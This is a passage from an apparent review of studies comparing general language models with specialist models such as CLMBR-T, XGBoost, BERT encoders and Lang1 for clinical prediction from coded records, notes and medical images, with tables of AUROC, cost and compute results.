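On EHRSHOT, the three methods performed about equally well. In paired tests corrected for multiple comparisons, the Qwen3 embedding beat CLMBR-T on three tasks, lost on two and showed no significant difference on ten. It beat the trees on two tasks and lost to them on three. Matching CLMBR-T is a good result for a general model, because CLMBR-T was pretrained on records from the same health system as EHRSHOT. Combining the Qwen3 and CLMBR-T embeddings helped a little, which suggests that each holds some information the other lacks.

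The trees' score depended heavily on how the researchers built the counts. In the May 2025 preprint, Hegselmann and colleagues used plain code counts, and the trees scored 0.719. For the journal version, they added laboratory values, other recorded results and the period in which each event occurred, and the score rose to 0.777. That 0.058 gain is several times larger than any gap between the three single methods on EHRSHOT. Both pretrained models would have looked clearly better than the trees if the comparison had still used plain code counts.

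In the UK Biobank, the Qwen3 embedding beat CLMBR-T on six of 25 tasks and lost on none. CLMBR-T could use only 16% of the codes there, which accounted for 25% of the recorded events. To test the effect of this, Hegselmann and colleagues gave Qwen3 only the codes that CLMBR-T could use. Qwen3's average score fell from 0.751 to 0.743, compared with 0.736 for CLMBR-T, and it beat CLMBR-T on only two tasks. So about half of Qwen3's small lead came from its ability to use any code that has a description.

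In the UK Biobank, the trees did best on hospitalisation, with 0.709 against 0.698 for Qwen3, but did much worse than Qwen3 on new diagnoses, with 0.634 against 0.743. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of training trees when very few people have the outcome. The UK Biobank records also had no usable laboratory values, which the trees could benefit from on EHRSHOT.

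Embeddings from a large model take far longer to compute. On the same eight H200 GPUs, CLMBR-T processed the EHRSHOT benchmark in about 6 minutes and Qwen3 took 21 hours and 49 minutes. Part of the difference arises because Qwen3's instruction names the outcome, so the model has to process a record again for each task. This raised the number of texts from 406,379 to 1,161,412. Each text still took only about half a second on one GPU, which would be practical for a hospital processing a daily list of patients. However, using CLMBR-T on the UK Biobank required matching the Biobank's codes to the model's vocabulary, which took about two weeks of work.

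### Letting a general model prepare the record

An embedding of a long record may obscure the few facts that matter. Demirel and colleagues therefore had GPT5-Mini fill in a checklist, which they call a rubric, or write a risk assessment, and embedded that instead of the original record. With the same embedding model and all training patients, the same kind of classifier scored 0.763 on the checklist and 0.699 on the original text.

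They then removed parts of the assessment to see what it contributed.

| Text that the classifier used (average AUROC) | 10 patients per class | All training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | 0.609 | 0.699 |
| Relevant facts only | 0.662 | 0.737 |
| Assessment with the interpretation removed | 0.687 | 0.770 |
| Full assessment | 0.701 | 0.772 |

GPT5-Mini's interpretation of the risk helped slightly when there were few labelled patients and made almost no difference when there were many. Most of the gain came from choosing and organising the facts. The assessment without interpretation did better than the plain list of facts, perhaps because it also showed which important information was missing.

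Demirel and colleagues conclude that their method, which uses written assessments, significantly outperforms count-based models. But their count baseline used codes without laboratory values, a serious handicap when five of the 15 tasks are to predict a laboratory result. Hegselmann and colleagues built stronger count-based tree models, and the two teams used nearly the same test patients for nine tasks. On the three hospital-operations tasks, such as predicting transfer to intensive care, the tree models averaged 0.824 and the written assessments 0.802. On the six new-diagnosis tasks, the tree models averaged 0.758 and the written assessments 0.770. Both averaged 0.78 over all nine tasks. The comparison is rough because the two teams tuned their models differently, but it gives no reason to expect written assessments to beat well-built count-based models when labels are plentiful.

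Rewriting cost about $50 per task because GPT5-Mini had to process every record. To avoid this, Demirel and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write a program that fills in the checklist for later patients without a language model. The program's average AUROC was 0.756, close to the original method's 0.763. GPT-5.2 also wrote programs that turn the checklist into columns for XGBoost, and with all training patients this gave the best results of any method in the study on the laboratory tasks. In this setup, a small specialist model makes the predictions, and the general model chooses its inputs. A doctor can inspect those inputs before they are used. For low blood sodium, for example, they included the last sodium measurements, kidney disease and drugs known to lower sodium.

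### When few patients have a known outcome

General models have their clearest advantage when labels are scarce. Hegselmann and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of patients with and without each outcome. With eight patients in each group, the Qwen3 embedding significantly beat the trees on eight of the 15 EHRSHOT tasks and lost on none. With 64 in each group, the trees had caught up, and the embedding won on one task and lost on two.

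Qwen3's advantage over CLMBR-T was smaller. On EHRSHOT, it had four wins and one loss with eight patients per class, and three wins and two losses with 64. The journal article originally reported two wins and no losses with eight, and four wins and no losses with 64, but *Author Correction* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026) explains that these were the UK Biobank counts, quoted by mistake. In the UK Biobank, Qwen3 had almost no advantage over trees with eight patients per class, winning two of 25 tasks and losing one.

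Zero-shot prompting can also predict better at this scale. On EHRSHOT, prompting GPT5-Mini scored 0.644, while CLMBR-T and the count-based trees each scored about 0.60 when Demirel and colleagues trained their classifiers on ten patients per class. However, a classifier trained on GPT5-Mini's written assessments of the same ten patients per class did better than the prompt alone, so a hospital with even 20 labelled patients should use them.

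With 128 patients per class, fine-tuning a large model gave worse predictions than leaving the embedding model unchanged and training only a logistic regression on its embeddings. Hegselmann and colleagues reached 0.719 by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no, 0.717 by fine-tuning the embedding model, and 0.733 with the logistic regression. They could run only a limited search for good training settings, so better tuning might change the order.

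Even a small set of labelled examples can require data from many patients when the outcome is rare. The experiment with eight examples per class used another eight positive cases to choose the classifier's settings. If 1% of patients have the outcome, a hospital would need outcomes for about 1,600 patients to find those 16 positive cases.

### Training the general model on local records

Gupta and colleagues used far more data and got better results by changing the general model itself. Their method, tEHR, trains Mistral-7B in two stages on the records of 291,702 patients in MIMIC-IV.

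In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in unlabelled patient histories. It learns, for instance, which drugs and test results tend to follow a diagnosis of heart failure, and in what order. In the second stage, the model and an added final layer learn from labelled patients to output a probability p, by reducing the loss

loss = −[ y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 otherwise. If a patient dies after the model gave a 10% risk, the loss is 2.3. With a 60% risk it would have been 0.5.

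Gupta and colleagues compared the result with specialist models on four tasks. One of the specialist models, the code Transformer, is a record foundation model that they trained from scratch on the same hospital's codes.

| Model (AUROC) | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | 0.559 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.528 |
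| XGBoost on code counts | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| CLMBR-T, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.762 | 0.915 | 0.762 |
| Code Transformer | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Mistral-7B, both stages | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |

The trained Mistral-7B scored highest on every task in both AUROC and AUPRC. For death in intensive care, it led the code Transformer by 0.021, which is too large a gap to be chance in a test set with 715 deaths.

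This lead is easier to judge by counting alerts and the deaths they catch. At the alert thresholds that Gupta and colleagues chose using validation patients, Mistral-7B would flag about 820 of the 9,343 intensive-care stays and catch 347 of the deaths. XGBoost would flag about 860 and catch 285. The code Transformer would catch almost exactly as many deaths as Mistral-7B, but with about 950 alerts.

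Mistral-7B's risk estimates were also good. Its Brier score for death in intensive care was 0.055, compared with 0.061 for XGBoost and 0.071 for predicting the average risk for everyone. Its calibration slope was 0.90. Fine-tuned CLMBR-T had a slope of 0.49, so its risks were much too extreme even though it ranked patients well.

Training Mistral-7B for this task took 111 GPU-hours, almost the same as the code Transformer's 112. Mistral-7B is slower to run, however, taking about 0.3 seconds per patient, compared with 0.009 seconds for the Transformer and 0.0002 seconds for XGBoost. These delays don't matter for one prediction per admission, but they add up if a hospital recalculates every patient's risk each time a new result arrives.

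Both training stages improved the prediction of death in intensive care. The AUROC was 0.778 with only a final layer trained on top of the original model, 0.794 with the first stage alone, 0.843 with the second stage alone, and 0.887 with both.

The first stage helped least with 30-day readmission, where adding it to the second stage improved the result by only 0.007. The other three tasks gained 0.032 to 0.067, and each had between 5,881 and 10,745 positive training cases, compared with 86,859 for readmission. Unlabelled histories may therefore help most when labelled cases are limited, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

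### Does the gain come from the words?

A language model may have an advantage over a code-based model because it has learned about heart failure from text before it processes any patient records. Gupta and colleagues tested whether this knowledge helps by changing the text while keeping Mistral-7B and both training stages the same.

| Input to Mistral-7B (AUROC) | Death in intensive care | 30-day readmission |
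|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.887 | 0.775 |
| Without the time between events | 0.887 | 0.772 |
| Without measured values | 0.851 | 0.752 |
| Descriptions swapped among the patient's own events | 0.791 | 0.728 |
| One new token for each code | 0.772 | 0.766 |
| Meaningless identifiers instead of descriptions | 0.766 | 0.736 |

The changes in the last two rows remove the meaning of each event but still let the model recognise when the same event recurs. When each code gets a new token, the model has to learn what the code means from the records. Its AUROC for death in intensive care fell by 0.115, although the model was just as large and went through the same two stages. Size alone therefore doesn't explain how well Mistral-7B did with the full text. Swapping the descriptions also made predictions worse, so medical vocabulary is not enough unless each description belongs to the right event.

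Gupta and colleagues report similar reductions on the other tasks, except 30-day readmission, where using the new tokens lowers the score by only 0.009. Readmission also has the most labelled cases. With enough of them, the model may learn from the records most of what the descriptions would have provided.

The 0.021 gap between the full Mistral-7B and the code Transformer is a fairer estimate of what the text-based approach adds than the fall to 0.772. The low score partly reflects that a large language model is a poor choice for data without words. The code Transformer never received a description and still reached 0.866. It was designed for codes and trained for 96 GPU-hours on unlabelled histories, while Mistral-7B had about 5 GPU-hours to learn its new tokens, partly because the sequences were much shorter.

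Two other results suggest that this gain requires a large model as well as descriptions. Gupta and colleagues used a language model's representations of the code descriptions to initialize the code Transformer's representations of the codes. Its score for predicting death in intensive care fell from 0.866 to 0.843, and its scores on the other tasks changed little or fell. They also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller language model, on the full text, using both training stages. It scored 0.822, well below the code Transformer.

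Part of Mistral-7B's lead over XGBoost comes from measured values, which XGBoost lacked. Without them, Mistral-7B's lead in predicting death in intensive care falls from 0.070 to 0.034, so they account for about half of it. Tree-based models like XGBoost can also use these values.

Shin and Kim's results are similar. Their LightGBM model appears to have used laboratory values, since their vocabulary has separate entries for low and high results of the same test. It averaged 0.864, while Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned on the text of the records averaged 0.853. Qwen3-1.7B is a small model and was trained only once, with one learning rate, so a larger model might have beaten LightGBM. But no study here shows a language model trained on record text clearly beating a tree-based model that had the same laboratory values.

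Descriptions may matter more when a model is used at another hospital. Shin and Kim trained EHR-BERT with and without them in Boston, then tested both versions on Stanford's records without further training. The version with descriptions averaged 0.772, and the version without them averaged 0.747. Nearly all of the difference came from readmission, where the scores were 0.631 and 0.557. Gupta and colleagues did not test their trained Mistral-7B at a second hospital.

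### Why does zero-shot prediction do badly?

When a general model is given only the record and an instruction, its input doesn't include how often the outcome happens locally, so its risk estimates may be far too high or too low. With the same definition of readmission, Shin and Kim found a rate of 6.9% in their MIMIC-IV patients and 23.7% in Stanford's. The missing local rate is a common explanation for general models' poor predictions, but it can't explain a low AUROC, which depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk.

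Another explanation is that language models handle long lists of numbers badly. Shin and Kim's experiment partly tests this, because their text described results in words, such as a lactate level above the reference range. The zero-shot models still did badly, so raw numbers cannot have been the main problem there. Llama also had no trouble finding facts in the list. When asked to cite evidence before answering, it cited findings that matched the record 94% of the time. Its average AUROC in that test was still only 0.549, so it could not combine these relevant-looking facts into a useful ranking.

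Longer inputs may still hurt predictions somewhat. Hegselmann and colleagues found that two older embedding models did worse with 8,192 tokens of a record than with 2,048, although Qwen3-Embedding-8B performed well with the longer input. Demirel and colleagues showed that shortening the record and organising it as a checklist helps a trained classifier. They gave their zero-shot models only the original text, so their study does not show whether a checklist would also improve prompting.

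The best-supported explanation is that a prompted model has not learned from patient outcomes. Three studies tested the same or nearly the same model with and without labelled patient data.

| Model and test | Zero-shot AUROC | AUROC after training on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, three MIMIC-IV tasks (Shin and Kim) | 0.646 | 0.853 |
| Mistral-7B, death in intensive care (Gupta and colleagues) | 0.559 | 0.778 |
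| Qwen3-8B, EHRSHOT (Hegselmann and colleagues) | 0.611 | 0.719 |

The middle row is the most informative because Gupta and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only a final layer on its internal state. That state therefore already contained much of the information needed to rank patients, but the zero-shot answers did not reflect it. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the researchers prompted an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B but trained the final layer on the original version.

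Putting a few solved cases in the prompt is a weak substitute for training. In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, two cases raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.611 to 0.636, and using four or six did not raise it further. All the cases had to share 4,096 tokens, so adding more left less room for each.

These tests don't show whether a model has to be trained on local outcomes. Shin and Kim's transfer experiment gives some indication, because they trained GLoC-EHR on outcomes in Boston and then used it at Stanford without retraining.

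| GLoC-EHR, one model for all three tasks (AUROC) | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| Stay of more than seven days | 0.867 | 0.758 |
| 30-day readmission | 0.798 | 0.640 |

The signs that a patient may die are much the same in both places, so most of what the model learned in Boston still applied. Length of stay and readmission also depend on how a hospital discharges patients and what care is available afterwards, which may be why those scores fell much further. The patients also differ, and the model could not use Stanford codes that were missing from its vocabulary. A hospital with too few recorded outcomes to train its own model could reasonably try one trained elsewhere to predict deaths, but should expect much less from one for readmissions.

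## Which predicts better from clinical notes?

Specialist models trained on tens of thousands of labelled clinical notes have beaten prompted general models in most comparisons. The main exception is predicting death, where the two kinds of model came within about 0.03 AUROC of each other in three studies. Notes should still suit general models better than coded records do, because these models were trained mostly on text.

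### Clinical encoders against GPT-3

In 2023, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* compared 12 language models on three tasks. The models had to judge whether a doctor's statement follows from a sentence in a note, search a radiology report for the answer to a question, and label the sentences of a discharge summary that call for follow-up, such as an appointment or a blood test.

| Model | Parameters | Statements (accuracy) | Questions (F1) | Follow-up (F1) |
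|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinRoBERTa, fine-tuned | 345 million | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.707 |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 345 million | 0.883 | 0.759 | 0.690 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 345 million | 0.852 | 0.684 | 0.677 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, prompted | 11 billion | 0.808 | 0.602 | 0.178 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 175 billion | 0.805 | 0.619 | 0.146 |

The first two models learned from clinical and biomedical text before fine-tuning. RoBERTa has the same design but learned from general text, and it scored lower on every task.

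GPT-3 beat the clinical models only on the radiology questions, and only when the clinical models had just 49 training examples. On the follow-up task, every trained model did better than GPT-3 after training on just five labelled summaries. The labels for that task followed conventions that are hard to guess. One category was "other appointment-related instructions", and a heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" took the label of the sentence after it. A model can learn these conventions from examples, but a short instruction doesn't convey them.

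GPT-3 is long out of date, and none of these tasks involves predicting the future. Later studies tested newer models on actual outcomes.

### Choosing among more than a thousand codes

*CliniBench* (Grundmann, Frick and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 generative models with three encoder classifiers at predicting a patient's discharge diagnoses from the admission note. The generative models were versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, while the encoders had 80 to 345 million.

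The public release of MIMIC-IV has no separate admission notes, so Grundmann and colleagues made them from discharge summaries. They kept sections such as the chief complaint, medical history and first examination, and removed the hospital course and discharge diagnoses. They also kept the list of major procedures, which usually covers operations done during the stay, so it may have given both kinds of model some information from after admission.

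They shortened each diagnosis code to three characters, which left between 1,038 and 1,616 possible codes, depending on the coding system and on whether the patients were in intensive care. Patients had 10 to 18 codes on average.

An encoder classifier has one output for each code. It computes a probability for every code and returns the 20 most probable. It can't predict a code it has no output for, and it needs training examples of each code.

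A generative model writes its answer as text. The full list of code descriptions would not fit in the prompt, since the ICD-10 descriptions alone take about 1.37 million tokens. Grundmann and colleagues therefore asked the model for a list of possible diagnoses and forced the output into exactly 20 short descriptions. A small embedding model then matched each description to the nearest official one. If a model wrote both "lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma", both were matched to the same code, so the generative models averaged fewer than 20 predictions.

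These are the results for the hospital-wide patients, in percent. Recall is the share of patients with a given code for whom the model predicts it, and precision is the share of its predictions of that code that are correct. Both are averaged across codes, with rare and common codes weighted equally. Mean average precision is higher when the model ranks correct codes nearer the top of its list. The last column shows how often the 20 predictions included the patient's main diagnosis.

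| Model | Recall | Precision | Mean average precision | Main diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTronS, fine-tuned | 30.5 | 22.7 | 35.3 | 80.9 |
| BioMedBERT, fine-tuned | 30.7 | 19.9 | 33.6 | 78.2 |
| M2-BERT, fine-tuned | 14.9 | 8.5 | 24.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2-72B, zero-shot | 27.2 | 11.1 | 17.3 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2-72B, five random patients | 18.9 | 12.3 | 17.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2-72B, five similar patients | 25.3 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 53.0 |

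GatorTronS, a model related to GatorTron, beat every generative model on all four measures, here and in intensive care. M2-BERT, the smallest encoder, had lower recall and precision than Qwen2-72B but identified the main diagnosis more often. Prompting the generative models to reason first had mixed effects and often made their predictions worse.

The encoders' lead was largest on the main diagnosis and much smaller on recall, because the generative models did better on rare codes. In the hospital-wide data, the rarest third of codes had at most 10 or 17 training notes each, depending on the coding system. A general model's training data may include a good deal of text about a disease that appears in only ten of an encoder's training notes.

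The prompt also put the generative models at a disadvantage. A doctor would take its request for "possible diagnoses" to mean explanations of the patient's symptoms, but discharge codes also record old conditions and circumstances such as a history of smoking. The prompt didn't tell the models to list the most likely diagnosis first, although mean average precision depends on the order. A better prompt might have narrowed the 29-percentage-point gap on the main diagnosis, but it is unlikely to have closed it.

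Grundmann and colleagues estimated the computation each model needs from its size and the number of input tokens. Training BioMedBERT for 20 passes through the ICD-10 hospital data takes about 571 petaFLOPs (one petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations), and running it on the 20,058 test notes takes 2.9. They give 4,211 for running Qwen2-72B on the same notes, but they seem to have swapped two columns. Scaling up their figure for Qwen2-7B gives about 2,330, which is still four times the computation needed to train BioMedBERT.

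### When do similar patients help?

For the last row of the table, the prompt included the five training notes most similar to the new one, along with their diagnoses. BM25, a keyword search method that gives more weight to rare words, selected the notes. This closed about a quarter of the gap to GatorTronS in mean average precision but hardly any of the gap in finding the main diagnosis, and recall fell slightly. Grundmann and colleagues also chose examples by comparing each note's codes with the new patient's true codes, which no hospital could do in practice. Even with those examples, Qwen2-72B found the main diagnosis only 62.6% of the time.

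Part of the gain came from matching the official wording. The share of Qwen2-72B's descriptions that exactly matched an official one rose from 5% without examples to 63% with five. The similarity of the examples also mattered, since random ones made the model worse at finding the main diagnosis.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*. They asked Qwen3-8B whether patients with one of 11 cancers would die within 90 days of leaving hospital, using discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The average AUROC was 0.858 with the patient's own summary alone, 0.818 with five similar patients added, and 0.809 with five random patients added instead.

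Accuracy still rose from 75.1% to 82.8% when the model was given similar patients as examples. The examples reduced the share of patients it predicted would die from 36% to 18%, close to the 16% who did. Predicting survival for everyone would have been 83.6% accurate, so the higher accuracy does not mean that the model became better at identifying who would die.

The two studies' results are consistent when we compare how well the neighbours and the note each predict the outcome. In the cancer study, the share of deaths among the five neighbours predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.72, far below what the model achieved from the note. The examples pulled the model's answers towards this weaker signal. In *CliniBench*, copying the neighbours' most common codes gave a mean average precision of 17.0, almost the same as Qwen2-72B's 17.3 from the note. Combining the neighbours with the note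 raised it to 22.0.

### Five tasks at NYU Langone

In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Lang1, a family of specialist language models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on a mixture of web text and 180 million notes from NYU Langone's records. They then fine-tuned the models on five tasks and tested them on notes from 2024, which were written after the pretraining notes.

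These are the AUROCs of the version with 1 billion parameters.

| Task | Input | Possible answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Discharge note | 2 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Death in hospital | Admission note | 2 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Length of stay | Admission note | 4 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Burden of chronic illness | Admission note | 5 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
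| Insurer refuses the claim | Admission note | 2 | 0.43 | 0.87 |

Lang1's scores on reading-comprehension tests rose steadily as it was pretrained on clinical notes, but its predictions stayed close to chance on every task until it was fine-tuned. Learning to continue a note evidently doesn't teach a model to predict what will happen to the patient.

The general models included DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-4o. The best zero-shot score for predicting death was 0.942, which was 0.017 below the fine-tuned Lang1. On the other four tasks, no zero-shot model exceeded 0.717, and the best one scored 0.237 below Lang1 on insurance refusals. The small gap for death still matters, because Lang1 put about 4% of pairs of patients in the wrong order, compared with 6% for the best general model.

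Fine-tuning general models narrowed the gap, but Lang1 still scored 0.036 to 0.068 higher than fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger Llama received only low-rank adaptation because training all its weights needed too much memory. A fuller adaptation might have done better.

Pretraining on notes improved prediction from the same number of labelled examples. For readmission, the pretrained Lang1 scored 0.07 higher than the same network trained on the labels alone, even with all 362,259 labelled notes. Lang1's advantage over general models of similar size was greatest when there were few labels.

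Lang1's fine-tuning at NYU also carried over to Boston. On MIMIC-III readmissions, the model scored 0.664 after fine-tuning on NYU patients and 0.677 after fine-tuning on Boston patients. Transfer between tasks was less predictable. Fine-tuning on readmission alone raised the model's AUROC for predicting death from 0.56 to 0.84, but fine-tuning on insurance refusals lowered it to 0.30, well below chance.

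Pretraining the model took about 30 days on 64 H100 processors, and Jiang and colleagues put the cost at $180,000. A large hospital group with several uses for the model could afford this, but a small hospital would find it hard to justify and could start from an existing clinical model instead.

Eric Oermann is the senior researcher on both this study and the one in which GPT-5.2 outperformed OpenEvidence. The two results don't conflict, because the GPT-5.2 study didn't test prediction.

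### Checking PET/CT reports for errors

*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (Warr, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can detect when a report's conclusion contradicts its findings. The researchers collected 30,633 cancer-scan reports from Oxford's hospitals. Known errors are scarce, so they created errors by swapping left and right, changing the site or severity of disease, or replacing the whole conclusion. The test set had 3,000 original reports and 8,500 altered copies.

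The study compared small BERT encoders, trained from scratch on about 24,500 reports, with three prompted general models. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the detection rate across the five error types and the share of correct reports that the model accepts.

| Model | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 4 layers | 6 million | 75.9% | 9.1% |
| BERT, 6 layers | 15 million | 94.4% | 5.8% |
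| BERT, 12 layers | 94 million | 94.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, best prompt | 70 billion | 84.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned | 70 billion | 94.4% | – |

Fine-tuning raised Llama's performance to that of the small encoders but no higher. It trained more than 200 million weights, 13 times as many as the whole six-layer BERT contains. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so an average report takes about 7 billion operations with the small BERT and 40 trillion with Llama, about 6,000 times as many.

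The false alarms matter because most real reports are correct. Suppose 40 reports in 1,000 contain an error of this kind. At the rates in the study, the six-layer BERT would catch 38 of them and raise 56 false alarms, while the prompted Llama would catch 34 and raise 136.

Performance on real errors is much less certain. The encoders trained on errors from the same program that made the test errors, which gave them an advantage over the prompted models. When Warr and colleagues withheld certain pairs of severity words from training, detection of errors with those words fell by 1.5 to 26 percentage points. They also found seven reports that doctors had later corrected. The best encoder and Llama each caught four of the seven mistakes.

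One weakness of prompted models was that their answers could depend on the order of the options. Gemma 3's false alarm rate rose from 16% to 71% when the "error" answer was listed before the "no error" answer, with no other change.

### Why did prompted models do better in *ClinicRealm*?

In *ClinicRealm*, the best prompted model predicted death from first-day notes slightly better than a fine-tuned GatorTron did. Even if the lead was due to chance, a tie would still differ from the results of other studies, where trained models clearly did better, but the studies differ in several ways at once.

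| Study | Task | Possible answers | Labelled training notes | Text per note, trained models | Prompted models | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Death within 90 days | 2 | 264–1,733 per cancer | 3,000 tokens | Qwen3 | Neither |
| *ClinicRealm* | Death in hospital | 2 | 8,750 | 512 tokens | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 | Prompted, slightly |
| Grundmann and colleagues | Discharge diagnoses | 1,038–1,616 | 18,596–119,025 | 512 tokens for most | Llama 3.1, Qwen2 | Trained |
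| Warr and colleagues | Errors in reports | 2 | 24,525 | Whole report | Llama 3.3, Qwen3 | Trained |
| Jiang and colleagues | Readmission | 2 | Up to 362,259 | 512 tokens | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o | Trained |

Newer general models are not enough to explain the different results. *ClinicRealm* and the NYU study both tested DeepSeek-R1, and in the NYU study it did worse than Lang1 on all five tasks. Model age could still account for part of the gap in *CliniBench*, where the general models date from 2024. Grundmann and colleagues read the MIMIC-IV licence as ruling out commercial services, so they tested only models they could run themselves.

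The number of possible answers has some effect on the gap between the models. When Warr and colleagues also asked the models to name the type of error, Llama's deficit against the six-layer BERT grew from about 10 percentage points to 17, or to 14 with a solved example of each type. But a trained model can also do better when there are few possible answers, since the widest gap at NYU was for insurance refusals, a yes-or-no question.

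Input length mostly worked against the trained models, so it can't explain their wins. Lang1 and the two best encoders in *CliniBench* received only the first 512 tokens of each note. Those encoders lost accuracy on notes longer than about 850 tokens, while the generative models' accuracy was steadier. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.8% of questions correctly on the longest quarter of records, compared with 96.4% on the shortest, but that task was finding facts, which is easier than prediction. Length may still explain the prompted models' small lead in *ClinicRealm*, where they could receive far more of each note than GatorTron.

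Differences in the amount of training data fit the results in the table best. Trained models had no clear lead over prompted ones in the two studies with the fewest labelled notes, but they predicted better in the three with the most. At NYU, training the same model on more labelled notes also improved its predictions of readmission. Predictions of death don't follow this pattern. Prompted models came within 0.03 of trained ones both in the cancer study, where the trained models had a few hundred labelled notes, and at NYU, where they had hundreds of thousands.

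The outcome being predicted probably explains more of the results than any of these four differences. A note often describes how ill the patient is, and medical writing covers the signs of approaching death well. Whether an insurer pays or a patient returns depends more on local practice, which a model has to learn from local cases. Shin and Kim's transfer results are consistent with this explanation.

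Readmission is the only task on which the studies really conflict. In the *ClinicRealm* preprint, prompted models scored well above GatorTron, while at NYU the trained model was clearly ahead. But the *ClinicRealm* test may have included patients who had already died in hospital. Until someone repeats the test without those patients, the NYU result is the better guide to readmission.

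## What changes when one model sees only one kind of input?

A chest X-ray classifier accepts only an X-ray, and many ECG models accept only the heart tracing. A general model that can process images accepts the X-ray, the patient's history and the blood results in one prompt. Anyone comparing the two has to decide whether the general model may use information that the task-specific model can't.

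### Three designs and one chest X-ray

Researchers can give both models only the X-ray to test which one reads X-rays better. They can also give each model every input it can use. This shows which complete system performs better, but not why. Researchers can also test the general model repeatedly, leaving out a different input each time, to see which inputs its answers depend on.

Suppose that a 58-year-old man has had a fever and a cough for four days. His X-ray shows a faint shadow behind the heart, and a later CT scan confirms pneumonia. The models give these invented probabilities of pneumonia:

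| Model | Input | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier | X-ray | 0.60 |
| General model | X-ray | 0.35 |
| General model | X-ray and history | 0.90 |
| General model | History | 0.85 |

The classifier does better on the X-ray alone, but the general model does better when each model gets everything it can use. In the removal tests, the general model's answer falls by only 0.05 without the image but by 0.55 without the history, so its advantage came mostly from the fever and cough, which the doctor already knew about. One patient isn't enough to show which model is better, because a model that answered 0.90 for everyone would also look good here. A real study would report an AUROC over many patients in each row.

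The design that allows all inputs often uses a weak baseline. A hospital could combine the classifier's output of 0.60 with the man's temperature and white-cell count in a small logistic regression model, which would be a fairer baseline than the classifier alone. Removal tests can mislead when inputs overlap. If the X-ray and a written CT report both show the pneumonia, removing either one changes little, even though the model needs at least one of them.

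The task-specific model can also be the one with extra information. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) includes conventional classifiers as a reference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those classifiers used measurements from three-dimensional regions that experts had outlined, so an expert had already located the abnormality.

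### How each model processes a scan

Most image classifiers in these comparisons are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image's pixel values. The first filters respond to edges, and later ones combine these responses into larger shapes, such as the outline of the heart. The network then averages the responses across the image, and a final layer turns the averages into a probability for each finding.

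A multimodal language model starts with an image encoder, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format as the model's text tokens. The language model then processes both kinds of tokens together and generates a written answer.

*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists the encoders of several open models. LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of 14-pixel patches, or 576 in total. Gemma 3 represents an image with 256 tokens. If these formed a 16 × 16 grid, each would cover about 2 cm of the width of a 35 cm chest X-ray. A token holds many numbers, so it can describe details smaller than the area it covers, but only those the encoder learned to keep.

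Shrinking an image can remove detail before the encoder processes it. If software shrinks an X-ray from 2,500 pixels wide to 336, each new pixel replaces a square more than seven pixels across. A fracture line four pixels wide becomes about half a pixel wide and blends into the surrounding bone. Classifiers often use shrunken images too, but they were trained on images that had lost the same detail. Tests of the newest models still limit image size. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) limited images to 768 pixels on the long side when testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

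A CT scan may have 300 slices, so a researcher who sends only ten to a model omits 97% of the scan, and a small nodule may lie entirely in the omitted slices. A maximum-intensity projection instead flattens the volume into one picture by keeping only the brightest point along each line of sight. A small bright lymph node disappears from this picture if a brighter organ lies in front of or behind it.

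*Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging Using Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography* (2026) tested GPT-5 on projections of the scans from 120 patients, not the full volumes. GPT-5 identified 5 of the 35 patients with cancer in abdominal lymph nodes, while radiologists identified 20. Its accuracy was 73%, compared with 71% for calling every patient negative. These results are a poor guide to what GPT-5 could do with the full volumes.

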